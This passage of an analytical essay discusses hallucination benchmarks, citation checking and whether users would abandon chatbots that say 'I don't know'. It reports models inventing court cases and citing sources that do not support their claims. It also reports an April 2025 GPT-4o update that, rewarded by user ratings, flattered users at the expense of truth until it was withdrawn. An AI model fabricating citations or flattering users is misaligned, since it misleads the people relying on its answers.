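*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations. It starts with 950 questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, and follows each with further questions. The models have to cite sources for their factual claims, and an automated judge retrieves the sources to check whether they support those claims. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Search helped models cite sources that exist, but those sources often didn't support the claims they were cited for.

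Errors in a long conversation can build on each other. If a model invents a court case in its first answer, a user may ask what the judge decided, and the model then has to retract the case or invent a judgment too. AA-Omniscience doesn't measure this, because each of its questions stands alone. Opus 4.5 is several generations old, so 30% may overstate how often current models do it.

Together, the product audits and memory tests show no simple trend. Models from some developers now abstain on obscure questions when the prompt asks them to. In 2025, the chatbots in everyday use abstained less than they had a year earlier, largely because they could search. The most useful addition would be an audit of the 2026 models with search on and no instruction to be careful.

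### Would users leave a chatbot that abstains?

Wei Xing objected to all the scoring proposals, arguing that people want confident answers and would abandon a chatbot that often said "I don't know". If he is right, a better benchmark would only make developers choose between scoring well and keeping their customers.

The audits give his view some support. Non-answers disappeared from ten competing products within a year, as one would expect if users dislike non-answers. This isn't proof, because search also made it reasonable for the chatbots to answer more questions.

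Short-term user approval has also pushed a model towards pleasing people at the expense of truth, although this case involved flattery rather than abstention. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. According to OpenAI, small-scale tests had suggested that users liked the update. But the model became so agreeable that the public complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

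There is also indirect evidence against Xing's prediction. Google released a model that, like OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-mini, leaves about half the questions on a hard test without a full answer, and Artificial Analysis presented the Google model's low hallucination rate as one of its main strengths. Neither company has shown how many users stayed or left because of this behavior. Either company could find out by giving a random half of its users a more cautious version for several months, long enough for people to discover errors in answers they had liked at first.

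How often users would see an abstention depends on what they ask. Argon abstained on questions that the testers had selected for difficulty. If one in twenty everyday questions were that hard, and the model answered all the others, it would abstain on about 2.5% of questions, far below the third that Xing estimated. The one-in-twenty figure is invented, and lawyers or doctors would ask hard questions more often, though they also have more to lose from a wrong answer.

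A chatbot can search for an answer before abstaining. If it does abstain, it can still give the user any relevant information it has, as in the response that named Goldman and Ginet.

The best reply to Xing is that a product doesn't need one level of caution for everyone. A developer can already use the version 1.1 results to choose Fable 5.1 for a quiz app and Argon for a hospital. A developer can also adjust a single model with a system prompt or a confidence filter. But smaller models often follow stated thresholds badly, so the hospital would have to test its assistant on its own questions before relying on it. No fixed setting suits a general chatbot, because the same person may ask it for a crossword answer and then for a drug dose.
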